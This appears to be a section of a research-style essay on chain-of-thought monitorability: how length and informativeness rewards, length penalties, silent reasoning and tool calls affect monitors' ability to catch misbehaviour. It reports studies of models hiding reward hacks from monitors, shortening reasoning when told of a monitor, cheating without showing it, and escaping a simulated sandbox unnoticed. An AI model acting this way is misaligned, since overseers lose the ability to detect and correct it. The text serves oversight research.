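### Text written to earn a reward

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) compared a length reward with a reward for informative reasoning. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to pass the visible tests on programming problems with code that didn't really work, and to hide this from a monitor. The monitor, which read only the chain of thought, caught 1.4% of these hacks.

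Rewarding the model for each token in its chain of thought raised this to just 3.9%. The other reward raised it to 37.4%, although the chains were almost the same length (237 and 233 tokens on average). So the model could write more without revealing more. This was a hard test, because the model had already learned to hide its cheating, and a length reward might do better on an ordinary model. But it is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that rewarding length does little to make misbehaviour easier to see.

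Their reward measures how much a chain of thought reveals about the output that follows it. GRPO already generates several rollouts of each problem, so the program can score each output under its own chain and under all the chains in the group. For output o and its chain z, the reward is

(1/|o|) × [log P(o | z) − log(average of P(o | z′) over the group)]

where |o| is the output's length in tokens. Take four rollouts and an output of one token. If that output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If it has a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward is zero, because reading the chain was no help in predicting the output.

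A prematurely confident model therefore earns little from this reward, since its answer would be the same whatever it wrote. A model that reasons honestly about an easy problem and gets the same answer every time also earns little, so the reward alone is a poor measure of deliberation. Anwar and colleagues also penalise changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which makes it harder for the model to raise its score by inventing a private code. Without that penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of hacks but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other solutions, compared with 3.9% for the full method.

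Another worry is that scoring the chain of thought teaches the model what a good one looks like. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, but expects that enough pressure from such grading would cause one. It still aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

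Many deliberation rewards put pressure on the wording of the reasoning, some much more than others. With a process reward model, the model can gain by making its reasoning look sound. A bonus for words such as "wait" would have the same fault in a simpler form. A length reward does not depend on what the text says, so it puts limited pressure on the content. Under progressive confidence shaping, the wording matters only through its effect on the forced answers. That probably makes it safer for oversight than a process reward model, although a model that learned to withhold its answer would produce reasoning that is harder to follow.

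Oversight could degrade even when no reward is computed from the chain of thought. If a developer reads chains of thought to find loopholes, fixes the loopholes and trains again, the models that survive this cycle may be those whose cheating doesn't show in their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists this as one way that could happen.

### When shorter reasoning was more faithful

One set of experiments found that a length penalty made models' reasoning easier to oversee, which suggests that longer reasoning is not always better for oversight. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's length penalty, which rewards short correct answers more than long ones. They asked each model 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a hint, and kept only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. A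 language model, GPT-5.1-mini, judged a chain of thought faithful if the hint appeared in it as a reason for the answer.

Faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. Across models and checkpoints, it rose roughly in proportion to how much the training had shortened responses on MATH-500. The penalised model was also more likely to acknowledge using the hint when the researchers asked it afterwards, even when it was given a chain of thought generated by the original model.

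Arora and Zanette reported that their penalty reduced faithfulness, but when later researchers applied a stricter judge to the same checkpoints, faithfulness rose with the penalty. The difference comes largely from how faithfulness was defined. Arora and Zanette searched for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so they counted a chain as faithful even if the model wrote that the professor favours B but it should think for itself. The stricter judge rejected such chains because the model mentioned the hint but denied its influence. When the later researchers used a keyword search instead, they largely reproduced the original decline. The hint's position in the prompt also changed the rates considerably.

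The detector used by Gai and colleagues also counts mentions, so their result could mean that the model discloses the hint's influence more often, or only that it discusses the hint more often before rejecting it. Rejecting a misleading hint is good behaviour when the rejection is real, but the detector doesn't measure whether it is.

The shift to shorter responses explains only part of the gain in faithfulness. Among Qwen3-4B's responses of similar length, those from the penalised model were still more faithful. The researchers estimated that about 59% of the increase under the strongest penalty remained after accounting for length, and they didn't find out what caused it.

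Anwar and colleagues found the opposite when they shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B. They had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility. Their monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

| Benchmark | Before shortening | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
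|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The declines are small, and a judge that looks for missing steps will tend to find more of them in shorter text. But the two tests measure different things, so I see no need to dismiss either result.

A chain of thought can omit several steps of a derivation and still mention the hint that determined the answer. The decline was also smallest on MMLU-Pro, which is the benchmark most similar to the one in the hint experiments and has many questions that need little derivation.

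The findings on deliberation and on length penalties could both hold if rationalisation is what hides a hint's influence. Rewarding gradual progress might reduce rationalisation by making the answer depend on the text, and penalising length might reduce it by discouraging filler. Neither set of experiments tests this explanation, but it suggests that developers shouldn't treat either longer or shorter reasoning as a sign of openness.

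Some of the monitorability lost through shortening can be recovered. Anwar and colleagues took the model after 200 steps and trained it with their reward for informative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, this restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On AIME, it restored only 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

### Reasoning that never reaches the text

The argument that hard problems force a model to write out its work weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, explains that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. On problems below the 40-minute level, a deliberation reward can make the model write out reasoning it does not need. The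 far smaller models in most experiments on these rewards probably depend more on their written steps.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on those tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Longer reasoning still seems to offer some protection against models hiding content from overseers. When AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it out over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had less control over their chains of thought when they reasoned for longer. Both studies gave models explicit instructions, so they don't show how often a model would hide something unprompted.

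The effect of further training is less settled. In OpenAI's March results, control fell with additional post-training, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from November, reports that reinforcement learning can increase it. The November researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. A developer therefore can't rely on the reassuring result in *Monitoring Monitorability* for a new training run, especially one that adds a reward on the reasoning.

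A model may also reason differently when it knows it is being monitored. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. A length reward that worked in training could therefore have much less effect when oversight matters.

### Reasoning that moves into tool calls

When a model runs code as part of its reasoning, a monitor can see from the program and its output what the sandbox ran, rather than relying on a written claim to have checked every case, which may be false. However, the program seldom explains why the model chose it.

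A monitor that reads only a model's actions can miss escapes from a sandbox. AISI tested this by telling models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of them. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

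Rewarding early tool calls could also make oversight harder. After training with Lin and Xu's timing term, a monitor would have only about a quarter as much reasoning to read before deciding whether to allow the first call. This hardly matters in mathematics, but for an agent that can delete files or send messages, the reasoning before the first action may be the most useful part to monitor.

### Checks before and after training

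Before adding a deliberation reward, a developer should build a set of tasks where the model can misbehave and the developer can tell whether it did, such as programming problems with hidden tests. The developer then runs a fixed monitor on the current model's responses and records the share of misbehaviour it catches and its false alarms. Running the monitor on the reasoning alone, the actions alone and both together shows how much the chain of thought contributes to detection. The developer should not use the monitor's verdicts in the reward, because the model may learn to evade it.

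After training, the same monitor reviews the new model's responses to the same tasks. Catching more misbehaviour is an improvement only if false alarms haven't also risen. To tell whether the improvement comes from better reasoning or just more text, researchers can compare responses of similar length, or train a second model with a plain length reward, as Anwar and colleagues did.

A hint test is a useful addition if it keeps only the answers that the hint changed and scores separately whether the chain mentions the hint and whether it gives the hint as a reason. The hint should appear at several positions in the prompt. The test also needs to be large, because reliably telling a rate of 15% from one of 22% takes about 480 independent responses from each model. Repeated attempts at the same 30 AIME problems aren't independent.

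The developer should also measure how many problems the model solves with no written reasoning. If that number rises during training, the chain of thought has become less necessary, even if it looks careful. The developer can repeat some tasks with a note that a monitor is present to see whether the model then writes less reasoning.

When an agent has tools, overseers should check how much it reasons before its first consequential action, and whether the monitor can still flag a bad action in time to block it. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. A chain of thought with no sign of cheating is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, and overseers need to check the hidden tests and action logs even when the monitor finds nothing.
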